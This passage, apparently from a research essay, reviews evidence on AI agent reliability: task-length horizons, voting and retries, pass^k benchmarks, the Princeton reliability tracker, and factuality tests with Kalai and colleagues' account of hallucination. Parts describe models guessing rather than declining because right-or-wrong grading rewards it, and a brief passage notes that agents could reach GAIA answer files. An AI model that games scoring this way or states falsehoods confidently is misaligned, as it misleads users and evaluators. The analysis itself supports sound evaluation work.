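|---|---|---|
| 80% | 19 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 90% | 9 minutes | 2.6 minutes |
| 99% | 52 seconds | 3 seconds |
| 99.9% | 5 seconds | 0.07 seconds |

The 0.07 seconds in the last row is too short for any useful piece of office work, which mostly shows that these curves mean little so far from the data behind them. METR's own curve, a log-logistic, fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, but Ord notes that the Weibull's 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long as the log-logistic's. He calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain", although much useful work needs a success rate of at least 99%.

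Another criticism applies to both the original model and the revision. An agent's apparent failure rate can fall with task length even if it never changes within any task. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of failing each minute on half of all tasks and a 10% chance on the other half. Its overall failure rate starts at 5.5% per minute. After 30 minutes it has failed at nearly all the hard tasks, so most of the remaining attempts are on easy ones, and the overall rate is down to about 1.5%. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a log-logistic or Weibull curve of success against task length cannot rule out a failure rate that rises within each task, however much data METR collects.

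Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether an agent's failure rate changes during a task. If the rate is constant, the agent should complete a one-hour task twice in a row as often as it completes an equally difficult two-hour task once. If the rate falls during a task, the agent should complete the two-hour task more often, because the second hour is safer than the first. Zhao found no clear sign of a falling rate for any model in METR's repeated runs. For the five strongest models in METR's older data, the results suggested a rising rate. In the newer data, they suggested a rising rate for three of the five strong models that allowed the most careful comparison, but for none of ten models when the analysis used only tasks with measured human times.

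Zhao's paper is a single-author preprint, and its result depends on assumptions that the data can't confirm, such as that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. If the effect is real, agents might be failing more often as they go on, as the non-reasoning models did in the running-sum experiment, or long tasks might be harder per minute than short ones. Researchers would need to observe the same task at several lengths to tell these explanations apart. Until they do, the constant-rate model is a convenient rule of thumb near the 50% horizon but a poor basis for claims about 99% reliability.

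### What voting and retrying can add

An engineer who can't make each attempt more reliable can have the system make several attempts and take the majority answer. If three attempts are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right with probability 0.729 and exactly two are right with probability 0.243, so the majority is right 97.2% of the time. This takes three times as much computation as a single attempt and cuts errors by almost three quarters. With five attempts, the majority is right 99.1% of the time.

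An agent that fails at random gets the full benefit of voting, but one that always fails the same tasks gets none. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) explains that as researchers draw more answers from one model, the accuracy of the vote approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right. On questions where the most common answer is wrong, more votes make a wrong result more likely.

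Real models fall between these extremes. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) uses a standard formula in which N votes whose errors have an average correlation of ρ are worth N/(1 + (N−1)ρ) independent votes. At a correlation of 0.3, eight votes are worth 2.6, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 3.3. Assigning a different problem-solving strategy to each attempt is meant to reduce the correlation, but it did not work in the mathematics competition that the paper describes.

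Combining votes from different models is another way to seek independent errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models failed, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that accurate models make more similar errors, as do models from the same developer. A company that combines votes from the best available models may therefore get less independent errors than it expects.

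Voting works better when there are many ways to be wrong. In an open-ended mathematics problem, wrong answers may scatter over many values while correct reasoning leads to one, so the right answer can win with less than half the votes. Arbuzov and colleagues argue that models' errors at the important tokens mostly differ from one attempt to the next, which would explain why voting has raised scores on reasoning tests. Errors can scatter far less on a multiple-choice question with one tempting wrong option.

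Retrying is more powerful than voting if there is a verifier, meaning a person, program or proof checker that can tell whether an output is correct. With a perfect verifier and independent errors, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time will succeed at least once in three attempts 99.9% of the time. When retries take little time or compute, reliability depends mainly on the verifier. Suppose the verifier approves every right answer but also one wrong answer in ten. If the agent retries until it gets approval, about 1.1% of approved answers will be wrong. Allowing more retries can't reduce that figure, because the agent stops at the first approved answer.

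### A million moves without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) shows how well voting can work when errors are nearly independent. The paper uses the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution with 20 disks has 1,048,575 moves. In earlier experiments, leading models could usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero beyond that.

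The researchers split the task into single moves and gave each move to a fresh copy of a small model, GPT-4.1 mini. Each copy received only the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, so it never processed a long record that might contain errors. It returned the next move and the resulting position. The system collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other, then passed it on.

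A small increase in the required lead greatly improves the chance of completing a long task. In the simplest case, where all wrong votes go to one alternative, a lead of k votes selects the right answer with probability 1/(1 + ((1−p)/p)ᵏ), where p is the chance that a single answer is right. Suppose p is 99.9%, roughly the accuracy that Meyerson and colleagues observed. Without voting, the chance of completing a million moves is effectively zero. With a required lead of two it is about 35%, and with a lead of three about 99.9%. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so the number of votes per move rises slowly even for much longer tasks.

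This works only if the system votes often. If each copy made 100 moves before a vote, independent attempts would rarely agree on the whole sequence. The number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the number of moves between votes.

The system also discarded any answer that was too long or in the wrong format instead of trying to repair it. The researchers had noticed that a model's answers tend to get longer when its reasoning goes wrong, and answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time. Such answers were rare, so discarding them hardly changed average accuracy. The main benefit was to reduce the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong, which happened more often than it would if errors were independent. Some correlation remained, and one move took 18 rounds of voting for no obvious reason, but the system completed all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

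Several features of the puzzle made this possible. The researchers put the known strategy in the instructions, so the models only had to carry it out. The position of the disks contains everything needed to choose the next move, whereas a lawyer halfway through a case has to remember much more. Each point has one right move, so a program can count identical votes, and the moves are so similar that a test on a sample predicts the error rate on the rest. A short conventional program can solve the whole puzzle, but the researchers chose it to study long tasks rather than to obtain the solution.

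Meyerson and colleagues distinguish carrying out a plan from having the insight to devise one, and they leave the second mostly to future work. They report promising early results on multiplying large numbers, where the system also has to work out how to divide the problem. Even when a model only has to carry out a plan, voting does not always help much. In Sinha and colleagues' running-sum experiment, majority voting improved a Gemma3 model's accuracy only slightly. The method also requires small steps with answers that a program can compare, and many jobs may be hard to divide that way.

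### How many trials it takes to prove reliability

Showing that a system is highly reliable takes many trials. If a system fails with probability f on each independent trial, it passes n trials in a row with probability (1−f)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below f, a tester needs enough trials that a system with failure rate f would have only a 5% chance of passing them all. Setting (1−f)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n = ln(0.05)/ln(1−f), or about 3/f. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 trials without a failure, and each tenfold reduction in the rate takes ten times as many. If one trial fails, the requirement rises to about 4.7/f. The same calculation determines how many miles a self-driving car must drive to demonstrate its safety.

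Reliability on long tasks is slow to test. If each of the 3,000 trials needed to show a failure rate below one in 1,000 is a different task that takes a full working day, one person would need about 12 years to do them all for comparison. Repeating 30 tasks a hundred times each takes less human work, but it shows only how reliable the agent is on those 30. Even showing a 95% success rate requires 59 trials without a failure, and METR's original 170 tasks ranged from a few seconds to many hours of human work. METR accordingly says in its paper that it cannot confidently measure horizons at rates such as 95%. A new version of the model may also behave differently, which would make the old trials much less informative.

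Testing the parts and calculating the reliability of the whole takes far fewer trials than testing the whole repeatedly, and Meyerson and colleagues used this approach to choose their voting rule. The calculation is reliable only if its assumption about how errors are related is correct. Their full run tested the individual moves directly. If errors on different moves are independent, more than a million correct moves in a row give 95% confidence that the voting system gets fewer than one move in 350,000 wrong. But the run is only one success on the whole puzzle, which by the same reasoning gives 95% confidence only that the system fails less than 95% of the time.

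## Experiments that run the same task many times

Running each task several times shows whether an agent fails the same tasks every time or fails at random, which a single average cannot show. Researchers summarise the results with two measures. Pass@k ("pass at k") is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k ("pass hat k") is the chance that all k succeed. Both are averaged over tasks, and both equal the ordinary success rate when k is 1.

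Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of success on every task. Over eight attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once (pass@8) is 1 − 0.4⁸, or 99.9%, and its chance of succeeding every time (pass^8) is 0.6⁸, or 1.7%. Another agent always succeeds on 60% of tasks and always fails the rest, so its pass@8 and pass^8 are both 60%. Real agents fall between these extremes. For an average success rate r, pass^k is between rᵏ, when every task has the same chance of success, and r, when each task either always succeeds or always fails.

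Pass@k is more useful when a verifier can pick out a good attempt. Pass^k matters to a company that handles the same request many times and wants every customer to get the right result. A single customer who asks once has a 60% chance of getting the right result with either agent, so pass^k can be low even when most customers are served correctly.

### An airline and a shop with simulated customers

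*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k to test customer-service agents. The benchmark has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. A language model plays the customer, following instructions the agent can't see. The agent can look up and change database records, and must follow a written policy. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. The policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so the agent has to work out what each option would save and carry out the better one.

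At the end of the conversation, a program compares the database with the one correct final state and checks that the agent told the customer any required figures. The customer's wording varies between runs, so pass^k on τ-bench measures a mixture of consistency and robustness to wording.

GPT-4o, one of the best models at the time, completed about 61% of the shop tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. Its pass^8 on the shop tasks was about 25%. That figure would have been about 2% if the model had been equally likely to fail at every task, and about 61% if it had always failed the same tasks. It must therefore have been dependable on some tasks and inconsistent on many others.

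Automatic grading can wrongly pass or fail an agent. Yao and colleagues note that an agent can pass after breaking a rule, for example by issuing a return without asking the customer to confirm it. Cuadron and colleagues later found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys. If the key is wrong, an agent that does the right thing every time fails every time, which lowers its success rate but makes it look consistent.

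### Pass^k for the models of 2026

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) reports the most extensive recent results. Its 507 tasks cover retail, travel bookings, car insurance, and internal support at an online bank and a consulting firm. Each model attempted every task 20 times. A run succeeded only if the agent made all the required changes to the database and no others. For 30 tasks, the agent's final message also had to meet certain conditions.

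| Model | Success rate | pass^20 | pass^20 as a share of the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 71% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 22.0% | 36% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% | 80% |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 31% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% | 21% |

The last column uses a ratio that *SEATauBench* (2026) proposes as a measure of consistency. The ratio usually falls as k rises, so it is only useful for comparing models at the same k. GPT-6 Astra's pass^20 is more than twice GPT-5.6 Sol's, but a company that looked only at success rates would choose Sol. Qwen3.8-27B has the opposite profile to Astra. Its pass@20 is 89%, so it completes most of the tasks at least occasionally, but it completes few of them every time.

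These pass^20 figures are higher than the standard method, from τ-bench, would give. That method takes every possible group of k runs from a task's n runs and calculates the share of groups in which every run succeeded. With 20 runs and k = 20, there is only one group, so a task counts only if all 20 runs succeeded. Li and colleagues instead raise each task's observed success rate to the 20th power, so a task with 19 successes contributes 0.95²⁰, or 36%. They chose this method because the standard one gives zero for many hard tasks, which makes models hard to tell apart.

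A simulated customer can also cause failures. In a sample of runs, two AI judges flagged 6.3% of the customer's follow-up messages for unsupported claims or contradictions, although human reviewers agreed with only about half of the flags they checked.

Other benchmarks with fewer repetitions show smaller drops, as expected. On CAR-bench, an agent benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from an average success rate of 67% to a pass^3 of 58%, and GPT-5.2 fell from 68% to 53%. *LOGIGEN* (2026) reports that its own model fell from 81.6% to a pass^4 of 56.1% on the shop tasks of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. If the model had been equally likely to fail each task, its pass^4 would have been 44%.

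*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that most benchmark results for agents that operate a computer still come from single runs. The paper compares repeated runs task by task because pass^k is an average, so it can hide cases where a change makes an agent more consistent on some tasks and less consistent on others.

### Twelve measurements for each agent

Pass^k measures only whether an agent succeeds. Rabanser and colleagues also measured how the agent reached the result, how it performed when conditions changed, whether it could detect its own failures, and how much harm it did. They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026.

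The researchers used 165 questions from GAIA, which require web browsing, reading files and multi-step reasoning, and which people typically answer correctly more than 90% of the time. They also used τ-bench, but kept only the 26 airline tasks that Cuadron and colleagues had verified. Every agent attempted each task five times under identical conditions. The researchers then repeated the tasks with five paraphrases of the instructions, with faults injected into 20% of tool calls, and with renamed fields and altered date formats.

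| Dimension | Metric | How the score is calculated |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed |
| | Types of action | Similarity of the mix of actions between runs |
| | Order of actions | Similarity of the sequences of actions, based on the edits needed to turn one into another |
| | Resources | Closer to 1 the less that cost, time and number of calls vary between runs |
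| Robustness | Faults | Success rate with injected faults divided by the normal success rate |
| | Environment | Success rate with changed formats divided by the normal success rate |
| | Wording | Success rate with paraphrased instructions divided by the normal success rate |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between confidence and success rate, among answers grouped by confidence |
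| | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the success has the higher confidence |
| | Brier score | 1 minus the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a rule violation |
| | Harm | 1 minus the average severity of violations, on tasks that have any |

Every score runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The robustness ratios are capped at 1, so an agent gets no extra credit for doing better under changed conditions. The researchers measured confidence by asking each agent, after it had finished, how likely its result was to be correct.

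The formula for outcome consistency gives the two 60% agents very different scores. The agent with a 60% chance of success on every task scores (2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 0.04, and the one that always fails the same tasks scores 1. With only five runs per task, though, random variation makes erratic agents look more consistent than they are. An agent with a 60% chance of success will often succeed in 80% or 100% of its runs on a task, and its average score would be about 0.23.

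Rabanser and colleagues calculate the overall reliability score as the unweighted average of consistency, robustness and predictability, using the Brier score to measure predictability. They keep safety separate because an average could hide rare but severe violations.

### What improved and what barely did

The final results are on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. In November 2026 the newest models it covered were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. It did not yet include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

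Calibration improved most clearly. The 15 agents' scores range from 0.36 to 0.93, and recent models do much better than early ones, which often reported high confidence on tasks they had failed. Compliance scores range from 0.67 to 0.99, and the newest models also break far fewer rules. Incorrect charges and refunds remain the most common violations.

Consistency improved much less. Agents tend to choose the same types of action on each run but carry them out in a different order, with scores of 0.77 to 0.90 for types and 0.58 to 0.78 for order. Varying the order does no harm if the result is right, but it makes an agent's work harder to audit. The amount of computation also varies a lot between runs, especially on GAIA, which makes costs hard to predict.

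On GAIA, agents also barely improved at telling their successes from their failures, and some of the newest models got worse. The agent with the highest success rate on the tracker, 80%, has a discrimination score of 0.54, compared with about 0.5 for random confidence. The paper is inconsistent about discrimination on τ-bench. Its main text reports a general improvement, but an appendix caption describes most models' confidence as uninformative about correctness.

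Rewording the instructions affected some agents more than technical faults did. The paraphrases imitated real users, with typos, abbreviations and incomplete sentences. Scores for wording ranged from 0.76 to 0.96, so the most sensitive agent lost about a quarter of its success rate. With injected faults, 13 of the 15 agents scored at least 0.92. The effect of wording was stronger on GAIA than on τ-bench, where a reworded request still leads to a small set of possible actions. On GAIA, a slight misreading can lead an agent to run a different web search, and later steps then build on the mistake.

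More surprisingly, smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more between runs. Judging by the tracker's figures, part of the explanation seems to be simpler.

| Success rate | Number of agents | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 75% to 80% | 4 | 0.81 to 0.87 |
| 44% to 71% | 8 | 0.55 to 0.73 |
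| 17% to 28% | 3 | 0.69 to 0.80 |

The least successful agent completes 17% of tasks but scores 0.80 for outcome consistency, because it fails most tasks every time. Some models also become more consistent on harder GAIA questions, probably because they nearly always get them wrong.

The table also complicates the paper's main conclusion, that two years of rapid progress in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. The four most successful agents are also the four most consistent, and the six agents with the highest success rates also have the highest overall reliability scores. Success rates on the tracker range from 17% to 80% and overall reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87, but the two scales aren't comparable. Robustness was already close to its maximum for many early models, so the overall score had less room to rise.

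Comparing each company's successive models is more persuasive. According to Princeton, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were noticeably more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA.

### Weaknesses of the measurements

Two benchmarks can't represent all the work people might give agents. The 26 airline tasks are also a small sample, so a single task changes a success rate by almost four percentage points. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) notes that τ-bench tasks take only minutes, so they provide little evidence about consistency over a day's work.

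Rabanser and colleagues used only one scaffold for each benchmark, meaning the software that gives a model its tools and feeds back the results. A better scaffold might catch errors that the model misses. The researchers also set the models' temperature, which controls how random their outputs are, to zero wherever they could. The remaining differences between runs came from sources such as rounding on busy servers. Agents in ordinary use often run with more randomness, so they may be less consistent than the agents in these tests.

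The high scores for handling faults deserve particular caution. In the researchers' published pseudocode, the test software retries a faulty call up to three times, with a 30% chance of recovery on the first retry, 50% on the second and 70% on the third. If the real test worked this way, only about one fault in ten reached the agent, affecting about 2% of all calls.

Li and colleagues got a very different result when they sorted failed runs by their most obvious problem. On average, 80% of a model's failures involved an error message, a failed lookup or an unmet precondition from which the agent did not recover. The share was 97% for GPT-6 Astra. Retrying solves a brief network fault, but an agent that has looked up the wrong order needs to notice its mistake. Agents may therefore handle broken tools well but recover poorly from their own errors.

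The researchers used GPT-4o to judge whether agents had broken rules and how serious each violation was, and they acknowledge that its judgments may be unreliable. A mistake about severity could change the best models' harm scores a lot, because the score depends only on tasks with violations, and these models have few of them.

The equal weights are a choice, as the researchers acknowledge. A bank might care far more about consistent outcomes than about consistent costs, and someone who wants ideas for a novel may prefer an agent that varies. A less obvious problem is that the Brier score depends partly on the success rate. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence scores 0.84, while one that succeeds 50% of the time and always reports 50% confidence scores only 0.75. Part of the overall reliability score therefore rises with accuracy alone, although the aim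 is to measure the two separately. The most successful agent on the tracker has a Brier score of 0.81, slightly worse than if it had reported the same confidence every time.

The published version corrects the earlier preprint's formula, which overestimated the variation between runs and so made agents look less consistent than they were. Under the old formula, a task scored zero for outcome consistency unless its runs all succeeded or all failed. The corrected formula gives a score of 0.36 to an agent that succeeds on four runs out of five.

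The Princeton team also found that agents could sometimes access the GAIA answers, in a file stored with the task or on websites that host copies of the benchmark. They blocked access to both for the final version and report that the general trend remained after the changes.

### Evidence from other models and tests

Doubts about whether larger models are more reliable predate agents. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) compared models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. Larger models with more training in following instructions got more answers right overall. But they still failed some questions that people find easy, so users could not find a level of difficulty below which they could trust the answers. They also declined fewer questions, and so gave more wrong answers where earlier models had not answered.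 The newest GPT model tested was GPT-4, and the models answered questions without acting as agents, so the trend in the title is not evidence about the systems of 2026.

When a model seems to get an easy benchmark question wrong, the question itself may be faulty. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), Vendrow and colleagues checked questions from 15 popular benchmarks and removed or corrected the faulty ones. Faulty questions explained some of the apparent failures, but leading models still made mistakes on the cleaned versions, including on elementary mathematics problems.

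Results on the verified τ-bench tasks were similar. When Rabanser and colleagues removed the flawed tasks, success rates rose considerably, and calibration improved because agents were no longer penalized for being confident about correct work. But consistency did not reliably improve, so faulty grading cannot explain most of the variation between runs.

The results of Li and colleagues are the closest thing to an independent check with newer models. Rabanser and colleagues' formula for outcome consistency uses only the average success rate and how much it varies between tasks, so the score can be estimated from the averages and standard errors that Li and colleagues published. The estimates are about 0.63 for GPT-5.4, 0.62 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.86 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.85 for Claude Opus 5.

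Astra was much more consistent than OpenAI's two earlier models even though its success rate was lower. This supports the view that accuracy and consistency are separate properties. It also shows that consistency can improve a great deal from one model to the next, despite the slow progress up to mid-2026. However, the evidence comes from a single benchmark, and Astra is consistent partly because it fails the same tasks every time. The researchers estimate that Astra would succeed on all 20 runs for about 47% of tasks, compared with 22% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it would still fail at least once on more than half of them.

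## Tests of factual accuracy, and why models guess

Factuality means not outputting false statements. AAAI (2025), a report on AI research from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, calls factuality "far from solved". It cites as evidence SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, on which the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered fewer than half of the questions correctly in December 2024. The report credits the test to Google, but OpenAI created it. Most researchers who answered the report's survey doubted that anyone would solve factuality soon.

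That figure measures how many questions the models answered correctly, but not how many false statements they made. A model that answers 45% of questions correctly might get the other 55% wrong or decline to answer them. If it declined them, it would be perfectly factual by AAAI's definition.

### SimpleQA without web search

SimpleQA has 4,326 questions with short answers that don't change over time, such as the years in which the Mexican general Santa Anna was vice president. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models on these questions in February 2026 for *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, using default settings and apparently no web search. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from their published scores and may be off by a point because of rounding.

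| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% |

Only Gemini 3 Pro clearly exceeded the level that AAAI reported for 2024. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest accuracy, but it made far fewer false statements than GPT-5 or Grok 4 because it declined to answer a third of the questions. All four models had error rates at least five times the 5% limit in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI.

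### Scoring wrong answers apart from refusals

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder test that subtracts points for wrong answers. It comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. One asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. Models have no web search or other tools, and are told that declining to answer is better than being wrong.

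The Omniscience Index is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining to answer neither gains nor loses points. Jackson and colleagues also report a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that the model answered wrongly, answered only partly correctly or declined to answer.

In the first results, from November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. The best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8, and a program that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth. Gemini 3 Pro then scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. On the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 33 in April 2026. GPT-6 Astra led with 44 in early September, and Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54 later that autumn.

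The published figures also allow an estimate of how often some of these models were wrong.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly correct | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus (November 2025) | 36% | 31% | 33% | 49% |
| GPT-5 (November 2025) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (autumn 2026) | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |

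Both companies' newer models made fewer false statements, but mainly because they answered more questions correctly. Claude Fable 5.1 still gave a wrong answer to about two thirds of the questions it did not answer correctly. This hallucination rate was higher than Claude 4.1 Opus's, although the comparison is imperfect because the questions that a more accurate model fails to answer correctly are probably harder.

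A low hallucination rate is not enough either. In early September, the lowest rate on the leaderboard was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that probably declined to answer almost every question. The absolute error rates also overstate how often people get false answers in ordinary use, because Jackson and colleagues chose questions that leading models found difficult.

### Results with web search

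Models that can search the web answer nearly all SimpleQA questions correctly. In *HALLUHARD*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) cite accuracies of 90% for GPT-4o Search Preview and 95.1% for GPT-5-thinking with search, so at most 10% and 4.9% of their answers were wrong. About 3% of the test's reference answers may be faulty, which leaves little room for improvement.

Longer answers on specialised subjects are much harder to get right. Fan and colleagues wrote 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, and had another model ask two follow-up questions in each conversation. In the first three subjects, a claim counted as a hallucination if its cited source was wrong or did not support it. In programming, a whole response counted as one if it used a software package or function that does not exist.

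| Field | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | GPT-5.2-thinking, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

In these figures, a true claim with an unsuitable citation counts as a hallucination, so they are not rates of false statements. An AI judge made the decisions, and on a sample of about 120 claims it agreed with human reviewers 88% of the time about whether a source supported a claim. Hallucination rates also depend heavily on the subject. On LongFact, a test of long answers about well-documented topics, GPT-5 models had rates of around 1% even without search.

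In conversations that required citations, hallucination rates rose in later turns. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared later. Earlier mistakes similarly led to new ones in the running-sum experiment.

### Why training on true text still produces false statements

Kalai and colleagues proposed an explanation of hallucination in a 2025 preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, and published a revised version in *Nature* the following April. They attribute hallucination partly to pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text, and argue that this process would lead to false statements even if every training text were true.

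The proof turns a text generator into a classifier that sorts statements into valid and false. A pretrained model gives every possible text a probability. Let E be the set of plausible false texts and |E| their number. The classifier accepts a text as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and rejects it otherwise. To test the classifier, take half the examples from the valid training texts and choose the other half at random from E. Both ways of misclassifying a text imply that the model generates falsehoods:

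- If the classifier accepts a false text, the model generates that text with a probability above 1/|E|. The same text makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test. The mistake therefore adds at least twice as much to the model's rate of false output as to the classifier's error rate.
- If the classifier rejects valid texts, the model has given each of them a probability of at most 1/|E|. But a well-calibrated model gives the rejected texts as a group about the same total probability as they have in the training data. The valid ones can take up only a small part of that total, so most of it must go to false texts.

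Together these give the main result, in which V is the set of valid texts:

rate of false output ≥ 2 × (classifier's error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

If the classifier is wrong 10% of the time, the share of the model's output that is false is at least about 20% minus two corrections. The first is small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones, as with a birthday, which has 364 wrong dates. The second, δ, measures miscalibration by comparing the total probability the model gives to the accepted texts with their actual frequency. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could predict text better just by rescaling those probabilities.

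### Why facts that appear once matter

Classification is easy when there is a pattern to learn, which is why models rarely misspell words. But a stranger's birthday can't be worked out from their name, so if the date is missing from the training data, a model that guesses has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

To estimate how many facts are missing from the training data, Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The share of observations that occur exactly once in a sample estimates the chance that the next observation will be new. For example, a birdwatcher who has seen many species only once should expect to meet more unfamiliar ones. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear once, then about 20% of similar questions will concern birthdays that the data do not contain. A pretrained model will get nearly all of these wrong if it answers them. The facts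 that appear once are used only to estimate how many others are missing, so the estimate holds even if the model remembers them all.

The exact theorem gives a weaker lower bound on errors for small datasets, because it subtracts (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. For a well-calibrated model and a million examples, a 20% share of facts seen once implies an error rate of at least about 8%. With 100 million examples, this minimum rises to about 18%.

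Models also make false statements for reasons other than missing facts. They process text as tokens instead of letters, which makes it harder to count the letters in a word. They also invent references to publications, although most publications appear in many places online. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores such information less dependably than a database does.

The proof describes an idealised pretrained model, not a finished product. An earlier version, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), did not include questions or the option of declining to answer. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the earlier framework has no real notion of truth, since it counts as a "fact" anything that the source of the training documents could contain. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it produced a statement absent from Wikipedia,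 even a true one. The newer proof avoids this by separating valid from false texts directly, but it still assumes that all training texts are valid.

The proof also does not make hallucination inevitable. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* stresses that a model can decline to answer when it is uncertain. Developers can train it to do so after pretraining, although this makes it less well calibrated in the proof's sense.

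### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Models also guess because most tests discourage them from declining to answer. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a guess with even a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, so they may select the ones that guess. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found only one, WildBench, that gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even there, "I don't know" could score less than a reasonable answer with factual errors.

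Accuracy can be misleading, as two small OpenAI models show. On SimpleQA, o4-mini answered 20.6% of questions correctly and GPT-5-mini 16.0%. But o4-mini got 76.8% wrong, compared with 20.8% for GPT-5-mini, which declined to answer most of the rest. When the instructions said that only correct answers would earn credit, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's, and its wrong answers rose to 76.7%. A model's rate of false statements therefore depends heavily on whether it is given a reason to decline.

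Fan and colleagues found a related pattern when they asked models about obscure artworks and research papers, some real and some invented. The models declined to answer more often when the item was invented, and struggled more when it was real but little known. The researchers suggest that a model has often seen traces of a real item, enough to give a guess some chance of being right.

### How a penalty changes the incentive

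Kalai and colleagues propose that tests subtract points for wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, declining to answer earns nothing and a wrong answer loses L points. A model that has probability p of being right scores p − (1 − p)L points on average by answering, which is positive only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). The penalty must therefore be t/(1 − t) to make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t.

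| Confidence needed to answer (t) | Penalty for a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 point |
| 75% | 3 points |
| 90% | 9 points |

With a penalty of 3 points for a wrong answer, a model with an 80% chance of being right gains an average of 0.2 points by answering (0.8 − 0.6). At 70%, it loses an average of 0.2 points, so it should decline. The Omniscience Index uses a penalty of 1, which may suit a quiz but would be lenient for medical advice.

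In experiments, stating the penalty for wrong answers improved some scores. With a penalty of 1, stating it in the question raised GPT-5's average score on SimpleQA from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But with penalties of 3 and 9, all four models tested had negative scores, so they would have done better by declining every question. Stating the penalty is not enough if a model overestimates its chance of being right.

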